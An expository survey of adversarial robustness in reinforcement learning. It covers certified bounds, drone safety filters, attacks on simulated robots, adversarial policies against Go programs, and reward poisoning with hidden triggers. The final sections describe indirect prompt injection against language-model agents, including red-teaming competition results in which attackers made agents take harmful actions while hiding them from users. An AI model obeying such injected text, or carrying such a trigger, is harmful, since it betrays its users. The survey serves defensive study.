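2. Convert the budget into a distance between distributions. If b limits the sum of the absolute errors, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(b/(2σ)) − 1.
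3. Find the lowest score over all distributions of episodes within that distance. This reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, and a margin for sampling error makes the limit valid with 99 percent confidence.

Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different values of β for a simulated lunar lander, a pole on a cart and a machine that wears out, then compared the policies' certified limits on each task. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the limit, especially at large budgets, even when the final score was the plain average. On the lander, the limit rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8, where the policy had become too cautious.

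The worn machine example suggests that a risk-averse policy tolerates sensor errors better because it repairs the machine earlier. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine has reached the last stage of wear. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy has a lower threshold. If the policy waits until wear reaches 7, a sensor that reads 6 when the true wear is 8 can delay the repair until it costs 5. If the policy repairs at 4, a reading that is 2 too low still leaves a wide margin before the last stage.

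At large budgets, however, the certificates guarantee little. The lander's noise was σ = 0.05 and its budgets ran up to 1. The distance in step 2 is 0.68 for b = 0.1, 0.95 for b = 0.2 and almost exactly 1 for b = 0.5, where the certificate cannot rule out that nearly every episode is as bad as the worst one. Risk-averse training improves the worst episodes, so part of its advantage at large budgets may have little to do with false observations.

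The derivation also assumes that only the first observation is false, on the grounds that an early error affects everything later. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the 2021 work on policy smoothing showed that the worst-case attack uses its whole budget on the first step. But Li, Panda and Xiang do not prove the same result for their own criterion.

### Filters that act at run time

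A run-time filter intervenes while a trained policy is running and leaves the policy itself unchanged. CARRL, an early example that Li, Panda and Xiang describe, takes the action with the highest guaranteed value across all states within a set distance of the observation. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, July 2026) tested whether such a filter should correct the policy's actions or its observations.

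They simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone's policy chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. A near-collision means that two drones come within 100 metres of each other. PPO had trained the policy with accurate positions, and with those it almost never lets this happen. In the tests, an adversary falsified the satellite navigation:

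o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

Here o is the observation, s the true state and ξ a false state that differs from s by at most 60 metres in each coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. R sets the severity, from 0 to 1. The adversary makes drones appear further apart than they are and makes approaching drones appear to be separating.

Both filters first find the most dangerous situation consistent with the observation. Neither filter has access to R, so the designer chooses an assumed maximum. Suppose one drone is following another, apparently 230 metres behind and closing at 5.2 metres per second. With an assumed maximum of 0.7, each position may be wrong by up to 42 metres and each speed by up to 1.4 metres per second. In the worst case, the drones are 146 metres apart and closing at 8 metres per second.

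The action filter then calculates a safety margin called a control barrier function:

h = (distance)² − 100² − α × (distance) × (closing speed)

The filter requires h to keep at least 80 percent of its value in the next second. With α = 5 seconds, h is 5,476, so the next value must be at least 4,381. Holding speed would give 3,524 and slowing down would give 5,943, so if the policy chooses to hold, the filter makes the drone slow down instead. The observation filter gives the policy an observation in which the other drone is 146 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second, then carries out whatever the policy chooses.

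The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. The observation filter, with an assumed maximum of 0.7, had a large effect:

| Severity R | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the severities tested, the rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres.

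Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to each method's time horizon. The barrier function's horizon is one second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. The action filter interrupts these sequences. Their other tests fit this explanation. Raising α, which makes the action filter react to approaching drones earlier, worsened its results, and with α at 20 seconds it did worse than no filter. The observation filter did about equally well for every α from 1 to 20 seconds.

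With accurate navigation, the observation filter seems to increase near-collisions. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so 0.02 and 0.08 mean about 2 and 8 near-collisions, and chance could explain the difference. But an assumed maximum of 1 also raised the rate above that of the unfiltered policy, which Zongo and Wei attribute to false alarms. If the table's rates are accurate, a filter that is always on reduces near-collisions overall only when navigation is degraded in more than about a quarter of episodes at R = 0.25, or more than about a tenth at R = 1.

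Unlike the observation filter, the action filter has a formal guarantee, and Zongo and Wei suggest that this could justify using it where regulators require proof. Near-collisions still occurred in the simulation, even though an action that met the requirement was almost always available. The action filter's prediction assumes that the other drone will keep its speed for the next second, but that drone is also running a policy that changes its speed.

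Neither filter protects against errors outside its assumptions. With an assumed maximum of 0.1, the observation filter left the rate high once R reached 0.25. Both filters also assume the reported headings are correct, so an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

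## How much more damage an attack does than noise of the same size

Researchers can measure how much more damage an attack does than random noise by running the same policy under each, with the same limit on the size of the error. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) reports this comparison for four simulated walking robots (the hopper, the walker, the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant), using policies trained with PPO and no adversary. Each test changed the observations the policy received but not the physics, as in the SA-MDP.

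| Robot | Error limit ε | Return without error | Under random noise | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

In tests of this kind, ε usually limits the error in each input after that input is rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1. Noise reduced the policies' returns by at most 12 percent, while the worst attack reduced each policy's return by more than 90 percent. Returns can be negative because the reward counts forward speed and subtracts a penalty for effort.

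The ratio of attack damage to noise damage varies widely. The walker lost 34 points to noise and 4,326 to the worst attack, 127 times as much. The half-cheetah lost only 9 times as much to the worst attack as to noise. For the hopper and the ant, the loss from noise is too small to distinguish from chance, because each figure averages 50 episodes whose returns vary by hundreds of points or more. Each row describes only one policy, the median of the 17 that the researchers trained.

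### Errors that add up across the inputs

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose the policy's action depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of d inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each input may be wrong by ε in either direction. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of every error so that they all push the score the same way. Errors with random signs partly cancel. The shifts in the score are:

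attack: ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

random signs, typical size: ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

If all d weights have the same size w, the attack shifts the score by εdw and the noise typically shifts it by ε√d·w, so the attack shifts it √d times as far. The factor is smaller if the weights are unequal in size, and it drops to 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight.

The hopper has 11 inputs, so the factor is at most √11, or 3.3. The noise in the experiment was uniform between −ε and ε, so most errors were smaller than the limit. Accounting for this raises the factor to √33, or 5.7. Noise lowered the hopper's return by 158 points. An attack that did 5.7 times as much damage would lower it by about 900 points, to almost 2,200, but the worst attack lowered it to 79.

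This calculation assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the shift, but it may grow faster. If it grew with the square of the shift, a factor of 5.7 would become 33, more than enough to explain the hopper's entire loss. The calculation alone is therefore inconclusive. Attacks that line up the errors at each step without planning ahead provide better evidence.

### Errors that build on one another

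The researchers used five attacks besides noise:

| Attack | How it chooses the error | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Leads to the action with the lowest estimated value | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | Changes the policy's action as much as possible | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| RS | As for Critic, with values learned for a policy under attack | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
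| SA-RL | Follows a rule learned by trial and error | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | Learns which way to push the action, then calculates the error | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

Random noise requires no knowledge of the policy, but the attacks require some access to it. For SA-RL, the attacker only has to run the policy many times and record the rewards. The other attacks use the policy's network to calculate errors, so the attacker needs a copy of it. The Critic attack also requires an estimate of each action's value.

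Critic and MAD treat each step separately, whereas the other three attacks take later steps into account. The difference is clearest for the walker, whose score fell by 78 points under Critic and 155 under MAD, or 2.3 and 4.6 times the loss from noise. With 17 inputs, the √d argument gives a factor of up to 4.1, or 7.1 for uniform noise, so their damage was roughly what adding up errors across inputs would predict. PA-AD, with the same error limit, lowered the walker's score 28 times as much as MAD did.

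Planning mattered less on the other robots. MAD alone cut the half-cheetah's return by 82 percent and the ant's by 67 percent. The half-cheetah has as many inputs as the walker but faced errors three times as large. The ant has 105 inputs, so an attacker can coordinate more errors.

Suppose each position fix in the ship thought experiment can be wrong by up to 10 metres. If the errors are random and uniform, an autopilot that corrects half the offset at each step wanders around its line with a standard deviation of 3.3 metres. If every error is 10 metres to the same side, the ship ends up 10 metres off its line, 3 times as far. An autopilot that corrects only 2 percent of the offset per step averages out more of the random error, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 metres, but a constant error still takes the ship 10 metres off its line, 17 times as far.

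An episode also ends when a walking robot falls, so the attacker has to push it past the point of recovery only once. The hopper normally earns about 3 points per step, so with a return of 79 it probably fell within the first few dozen steps. The standard deviation of that return was only 2, which suggests it fell in much the same way every time.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of an attack affects the damage. It studied four agents that act on camera images and carry a learned model of their surroundings from one frame to the next. An attacker can line up many more errors in an image, since with 64 by 64 pixels d is at least 4,096 and √d at least 64. On ten balance and movement tasks, the most robust agent's score, averaged over a range of error sizes, was 0.82 out of 1 under noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under five attacks.

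On four of these tasks, they also limited the attack to some of the frames. These are the same agent's scores under an attack that lowers its own estimate of how well it is doing:

| Frames under attack | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 |

Adding noise to every frame gave a score of 0.91, so attacking one frame in four did about as much harm. Several clean frames in a row apparently let the agent recover. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to the agent's memory, which carries false beliefs forward. But errors in the plant's physical state also persist, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A pole that fell in the first half of an episode is still down in the second, even if the agent's beliefs are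 correct by then.

An attacker may not need a copy of the target, but would still have to train a similar agent on the same task. On one task, Zhang and colleagues used one of four agents to calculate errors and showed the altered images to the other three. The targets' scores averaged about 0.24 with one source agent and about 0.45 with another.

### What defence costs

Adversarial training reduces this damage but can also lower the return when nobody attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* uses a version called ARPO, in which the policy learns from observations that an adversary has falsified to minimise the return. Without an attack, the resulting policies had lower returns than ordinary ones, by 32 percent on the hopper, 55 percent on the walker, 68 percent on the ant and 72 percent on the half-cheetah. On a simulated humanoid, the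 return fell from 5,227 to 551.

In linear control, a robust controller necessarily gives up some of the performance that the noise-optimal one achieves. The ARPO paper argues that much of the performance loss it reports arises instead because training gets stuck before finding the best policy. In the ISA-MDP, the model the paper uses, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one, so training could in principle find a policy that is both.

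Their example has two states and two actions. Call the states low and high, and the actions climb and rest:

- In the low state, climbing costs 0.45 and reaches the high state 30 percent of the time. Resting costs 0.1 and almost never leaves the low state.
- In the high state, both actions earn 0.5. Climbing keeps the plant there 80 percent of the time, while resting almost always drops it back.

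The adversary can report either state as the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. Averaged over the two starting states, a policy that always climbs has a return of 1.03, and one that always rests has −0.65. False reports don't change these returns, because each policy takes the same action in both states.

Suppose training starts from the policy that always rests. Without an adversary, the policy first learns to climb in the high state, where climbing carries no extra penalty. The high state then becomes valuable enough to make climbing worthwhile in the low state too, and training reaches 1.03.

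Training cannot improve the policy this way when the adversary is present. As soon as the policy climbs more often when it observes "high", the adversary swaps the reports. The policy then climbs in the low state, which lowers its reward, and rests in the high one. Its return drops below −0.65, and training reverses the change. Climbing more often in both states makes swapping useless, but the return then falls to about −0.94 before it starts to rise. A method that only makes small changes that raise the return therefore stays where it is. In the researchers' plot of this example, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

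The example proves that such traps exist, but its best policy needs no sensor, whereas a walking robot's does. The evidence that traps caused the robots' losses is indirect. When the researchers changed the adversary, training produced better policies.

BARPO solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation depends on the solution of another. The inner problem finds the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by relative entropy. The outer problem adjusts the policy to earn the highest return when it receives those observations. The inner problem doesn't take the return into account, so the false observations sometimes help the policy. In the two-state example, the adversary swaps the reports whenever the policy responds to them differently. A policy that starts climbing when it observes "low" is actually climbing in the high state, so its return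 rises and it can continue to the best solution.

The full version of BARPO also trains on true observations, which the researchers call guidance. It gave these results:

| Robot | No attack: ordinary | ARPO | BARPO | Worst attack: ordinary | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 3,684 | 79 | 1,001 | 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 2,095 | 4,732 | 336 | 1,270 | 2,699 |
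| Half-cheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 4,837 | −213 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 5,024 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 2,825 |

BARPO beat ARPO on every robot, both with and without an attack, which suggests that much of ARPO's lost performance came from a failure in training and wasn't necessary for robustness. Guidance accounts for much of the recovery in performance without an attack, and the change of adversary accounts for most of the gain under attack. Adding guidance to ARPO raised the ant's return without an attack to about 5,390, above BARPO's, but its worst-case return was only 1,185.

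The new adversary also does better than the sensitivity penalty from earlier work, which uses the same measure of change but penalizes that change directly. With the penalty, the half-cheetah had a similar return without an attack (4,780) but a much lower worst-case return (1,443).

The designer still has to choose between performance without an attack and worst-case performance. On the ant, reducing the weight on false observations from 1 to 0.1 raised BARPO's return without an attack from 5,024 to 5,596 but cut its worst-case return from 2,825 to 439.

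*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) also weakens the adversary, but does so by adjusting the size of the adversary's errors to the situation. On a narrow bridge, a large error can make the task impossible, so the policy learns nothing from it, while on open ground the same error may be harmless. Under the paper's rule, the policy must still be able to achieve the worst-case return plus at least a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means that a return of at least 68 must remain achievable.

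On the half-cheetah, policies trained against one fixed error size were robust only near that size. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range of errors, and the adaptive rule with α = 0.6 did better still, with or without an attack. The main test attack takes a single gradient step at each moment, so the results do not show how the policies would perform against a trained adversary.

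### When robust training seems to make no difference

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, found that adversarial training methods were not consistently better than standard ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and two adversarial methods, RARL and a variant that trains against several adversaries, to train policies that balance a pole on a cart. When they then disturbed the observations, the actions or the pole itself, PPO often did as well as the adversarial methods or better.

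The disturbances in these tests followed fixed patterns, such as white noise, a sudden lasting step or a repeating wave, and none was tailored to the policy. On all four walking robots, the ordinary policy scored higher than the ARPO policy under random noise (4,628 to 1,815 on the walker, for example) but lower under the worst attack. An engineer who tested only with noise would therefore have chosen the policies that do worse under attack. Because the ranking depends on the type of disturbance, the two studies do not contradict each other.

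The pattern of the disturbance made a large difference. Step disturbances did much more harm than white noise, as the example of the ship with errors to one side suggests. In the observations, a brief pulse had little effect even when it was very large, while a repeating wave soon brought the return close to zero.

Glossop and colleagues found that training with noise rarely helped. Policies trained without it nearly always did best, even in noisy tests, and adding noise to the observations during training reduced the return almost to zero. Domain randomisation worked better on the cart. When they made the pole and cart parameters 1.5 times as large, the average error was 17.3 for ordinary PPO and 0.18 for PPO trained on the widest range of parameters. On a simulated quadrotor, domain randomisation had no clear advantage.

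### Why a weak attack makes a policy look robust

The "worst-case return" in these tables is the lowest return found so far, and the true worst case may be lower. Adding an attack to the test can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. For BARPO's ant policy, the lowest return under noise, Critic, MAD and RS was 4,171, and adding SA-RL and PA-AD lowered it to 2,825. These two attacks take a lot of computation because each needs its own training, so the researchers ran them only on the median policy for each method.

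An attack can even improve its target's performance. The Critic attack raised the return of ARPO's hopper from 2,101 to 3,156. This attack relies on an estimate of each action's value, and if the estimates are poor, the action with the lowest estimate may be a good one.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task. A score of 1 means that the policy kept its normal return on average over a range of error sizes. The SAC policy for the lander scored 0.97 against an attack that takes one gradient step but 0.59 against one that takes ten smaller steps, so testing with only the one-step attack would have made the policy look robust.

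More computation does not always make an attack stronger. The lander's DQN policy scored 0.79 against the one-step attack and 0.85 against the ten-step one. Both attacks target the policy's choice at a single moment, and the error that disrupts that choice most does not necessarily reduce later reward the most.

On the driving task, nearly all the policies scored close to 1 under attack, and Mohan and colleagues describe the task as largely robust. Their own figures give reasons for doubt:

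- The SAC policy scored 1.00 under every attack, but a defence that merely averages its last three observations cut the score to about 0.54. The policy clearly depends on accurate observations, so an attack that harmed it may well exist.
- The error limit for SAC applied to all 25 inputs together (the square root of the sum of squares), while for DQN it applied to each input separately. The same ε therefore allowed DQN's attacker a total error five times as large.
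- The PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that ruined other policies. The simplest explanation is that it takes the same action whatever it observes.

A relative score can also make an already poor policy look robust. PPO on the lander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, because the policy was hardly better than random and small errors happened to improve it.

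They also found that some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered the DQN lander's score under the one-step attack from 0.79 to −2.02. Averaging recent observations hurt SAC on the motorway but was the most reliable defence on the lander, where it raised SAC's score against the ten-step attack from 0.59 to 0.75.

Using one standard attack for every test would not solve the problem either, because the strongest attack varies with the agent and task. Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks across 80 pairs of agent and task. The attack that changes the agent's actions most was the strongest in only 12 pairs. Attacks on the agent's value estimate were strongest in 32, and attacks that make its actions more random were strongest in 28.

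A test must also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues compressed or smoothed the images before the agent received them, which reduced the damage from attacks designed for the undefended agent. Much of that benefit disappeared when the attack accounted for the compression or smoothing.

### What a test with noise can show

Testing with noise is a sound way to estimate how a policy will perform if the errors it meets in use resemble the test noise. If a robot completes 1,000 independent noisy runs without falling, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it falls in fewer than about 0.3 percent of runs under that noise. The result does not apply to errors that persist or repeat, as the step and wave disturbances on the cart showed.

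A noise test can also rule out a policy before anyone trains an attack against it. If the average return under noise is too low, at least one sequence of errors within the same limit must give a return that low or lower, and an attacker could use that sequence.

Passing the noise test gives almost no evidence of robustness to attacks, and running it for longer adds little. For a score with 11 inputs, random signs match the attacker's choice in a single step once in 2,048 tries, and in ten steps in a row about once in 10³³ tries. Other patterns also do harm, so a damaging sequence is more likely than that, but a policy can still pass any practical number of noisy runs and fail every time under attack.

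## Tampering that no limit on perturbation size describes

The tests and guarantees for false observations all assume a limit on how far a reading can be from the truth. But a policy can also fail when every reading is accurate. An attacker who controls another agent in the same environment can choose behaviour that leads the policy into a mistake. For example, a driver who has no way to add noise to an autonomous car's camera image can still swerve in front of the car.

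### Opponents that win without playing well

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of attack in simulated contests between two robots. The victim policies had trained for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which each policy trains against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze a victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. Because the victim is frozen, the opponent can treat it as part of the plant and train with any standard learning algorithm. The attacker has to play the victim many times but doesn't need a copy of its network.

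In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 percent without standing up. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 percent of games, but it beat the adversary 99 percent of the time. Like the coin toss in the three-state example, it was safe because it ignored the channel that the attacker controlled, although here the readings from that channel had been accurate.

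Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 percent of games, so the blocker's odd behaviour does not explain the result by itself. As with attacks on observations, departures from training did a lot of harm only when they were chosen to cause it.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's wins to about 10 percent. But a second adversary, trained against the improved runner, lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and it won at least as often as the first had.

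### Superhuman Go programs

Those robots played their games rather badly, so better players might have been harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before each move.

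The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the program with the new rule, and the second adversary found another weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97 percent of games to this adversary. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above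 99 percent.

The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of alternating training between program and adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

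| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Program gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
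| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The training-based defences worked well against attacks the program had already met. After nine rounds of training, it lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. The separately trained adversary still beat it at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the compute used for the program. But at 4,096 visits that adversary won only 4 percent of games, so the defence did increase the compute needed for a successful attack.

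Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same trick, as KataGo's developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The programs had trained on many rings and still failed when the shape changed, whereas a novice can learn from a short explanation how to defend a ring of any shape.

Later work on other games has mostly found the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several two-player methods, and a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against the best policy from every method. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated an earlier attack on the champion program for a computer card game, and the attacker won 90 percent of games. Attackers won 62 and 69 percent against two versions of Rubin's own program, which adds search, although both versions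 were only equal to the champion or slightly stronger in direct play. Search probably helped, as it did in Go, but Rubin's program also uses a different network, which imitates the competition's runner-up, so search may not explain the whole difference.

More self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit successive versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents gained about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. They used small networks, so a stronger opponent might gain more.

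### What becomes of the uncertainty set

The control engineer's definition of robustness still applies to a game like Go. The uncertainty set D contains every legal way for the opponent to play, performance J is the share of games won, and the program's robustness depends on the minimum of J over D. Nobody can calculate that minimum, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. As with the walking robots, a trained adversary gives only an upper limit on it.

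The methods that made other large sets manageable also fail here. The small-gain theorem requires a limit on the gain of the unknown part, and policy smoothing requires a limit on the total error. Legal moves in Go have no comparable measure of size, since a single stone can decide the game while a hundred others may not matter.

No practical program plays perfectly, so Tseng and colleagues also had to decide what level of performance to require. They asked that the program not lose through blunders a human would avoid, and that training an adversary to beat it take a lot of compute. With the second requirement, they limited the attacker's resources, as Cárdenas and colleagues did in 2008.

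In cooperative games, the worst case is uninformative if D includes everything a partner could do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used a game in which two agents have to collect coins together. An unrestricted adversary refuses to collect any, so every policy scores zero and the worst case can't distinguish a good partner from a bad one. The paper therefore restricts the adversary to rational behaviour, meaning behaviour that would make sense with some partner. This adversary exposed a real weakness. One policy relied on agents always passing each other clockwise, and when its partner didn't, the two blocked each other. The designer has narrowed D by judging which partners the policy will meet, and has excluded saboteurs.

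### Tampering before training ends

An attacker who can reach the training process can alter the policy itself. The policy that results is then a function of the tampering, K(d), and the requirement becomes

min over d ∈ D of J(K(d)) ≥ J₀

D might contain every way of altering up to n training records. This limit is clear, but calculating the minimum would mean retraining the policy for every possible alteration. With a million records and n = 100, there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose which records to alter, without counting the possible changes to each record.

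An attacker may do a lot of harm even when n is small. In the earlier example, action A earns 9 on average and action B always earns 8. Suppose the training log contains 1,000 trials of each. If an attacker changes a single reward for B from 8 to 2,000, B's average rises to 9.99 and the trained policy prefers B. If the software rejects rewards above 10, the highest the task can give, the attacker has to alter more than 500 of B's records. Checking the range of the data therefore protects this policy better than a strict limit on n.

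If altered rewards make a policy worse in general, ordinary tests should reveal the damage. A hidden trigger is harder to find, because the policy behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its observations. During training, the attacker adds this pattern to some episodes and rewards a harmful action when the pattern is present.

Suppose a learned autopilot takes the ship's last five position fixes as input, each to the nearest centimetre. It steers well unless all five fixes end in the digits 37, in which case it turns hard to port. If natural noise makes all endings equally likely, the chance of this pattern at each step is one in 10 billion. With one fix a minute, it would occur by accident about once in 19,000 years, and a noise test of a million steps would have a one in 10,000 chance of triggering it. Larger noise would not make the pattern more likely, because the last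 two digits would be just as random as before. An attacker who can falsify the fixes can produce the pattern at will without moving any fix by more than half a metre.

This trigger does fall within an ordinary limit on observation errors, so the autopilot could not be certified against every error of up to half a metre. A search for harmful errors would probably miss it, though. Mohan and colleagues list poisoned rewards and poisoned policies among the threats to reinforcement learning, but their benchmark tests neither. All three of its attacks look for small changes to an observation that push the policy's output in a harmful direction. The autopilot's output barely changes until the whole pattern is present, so these attacks can't tell which changes lead towards the trigger. A policy with a trigger could therefore get an excellent score on the benchmark.

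A trigger can also be a real event, such as a certain date or another ship making an unusual turn. Then no observation is false, so even a perfect certificate against false observations would not cover this case. The designer would have to show that the policy behaves acceptably in every situation it could meet, which nobody can do for a large network.

### Text that strangers wrote

A language-model agent is a program that reads text and acts through software tools, for example by sending email or editing code. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agents' observations include web pages, messages and files that other people wrote, and an attacker can put instructions there for the agent to follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

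In terms of the state-adversarial MDP, the hostile text is a false observation. The agent reads the words correctly, but they mislead it about what its user wants. The set B(s) contains every text that the attacker could put there. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of just 200 words.

Limiting the size of a change doesn't separate harmless texts from harmful ones. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a page of new text may change nothing that matters. The same sentence may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from a stranger. Penalising sensitivity to the observation helped the walking robots, but it would make an assistant worse at its job, because an assistant has to change its plans when an email says that a meeting has moved.

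Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025 and earlier, in 41 simulated scenarios. The attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

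The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was only weakly related to the model's capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped analyse the data, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants succeeded against every model at least once.

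An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a 0.5 percent success rate can lead to a successful attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts at that rate, or after 8 attempts at 8.5 percent. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would. That claim seems too strong, since the success rates also depend on the attackers' skill, and the competition did not count attacks that worked but left a visible sign.

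*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. The method resembles RARL and the alternating training in Go, but it trains the attacker against many defenders at once, because attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In scenarios from the competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on an older model than the human participants had.

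OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. Fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts on the new model succeeded in the same kind of scenario, a clear improvement on earlier models. GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest attacks and on task types that OpenAI had left out of its robustness training. It resisted more than half the attacks in each group, and 89 percent in the best one. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

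The Go results suggest one reason to be cautious about the 4 percent. GPT-Red could test and revise attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the old adversary also did badly against a newly defended program, but recovered after further training against that program. Gray Swan has repeated its competition with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

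### Limiting what the policy can do

A designer who can't describe the attacks can still limit the actions. Suppose something outside the policy blocks every action that is not in an allowed set A′. Then, for any policy K and any tampering d that leaves the plant and the block intact,

J(K, d) ≥ the lowest J that any sequence of actions from A′ can produce

The right-hand side has no terms for observations, opponents or training data, so the result holds for a policy with a hidden trigger and for one that obeys every instruction it reads. To calculate the right-hand side, the designer needs a model of the plant, as in ordinary control engineering, but no model of the attacker.

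On the ship, a separate device might limit each correction to 2 metres per step, while the crew checks the position by radar every 30 steps. In calm water, the autopilot then cannot move the ship more than 60 metres between checks, regardless of what it has learned or what position its receiver gives. The limit also means that a current of more than 2 metres per step will carry the ship off its line even when nobody is tampering.

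The rule against early passing in Go was a restriction of this kind, and it weakened play only slightly. KataGo with the rule still won about 46 percent of games against KataGo without it. The rule completely stopped the passing attack but not the ring attack, because the moves that lose a ring are ones the program needs in other positions.
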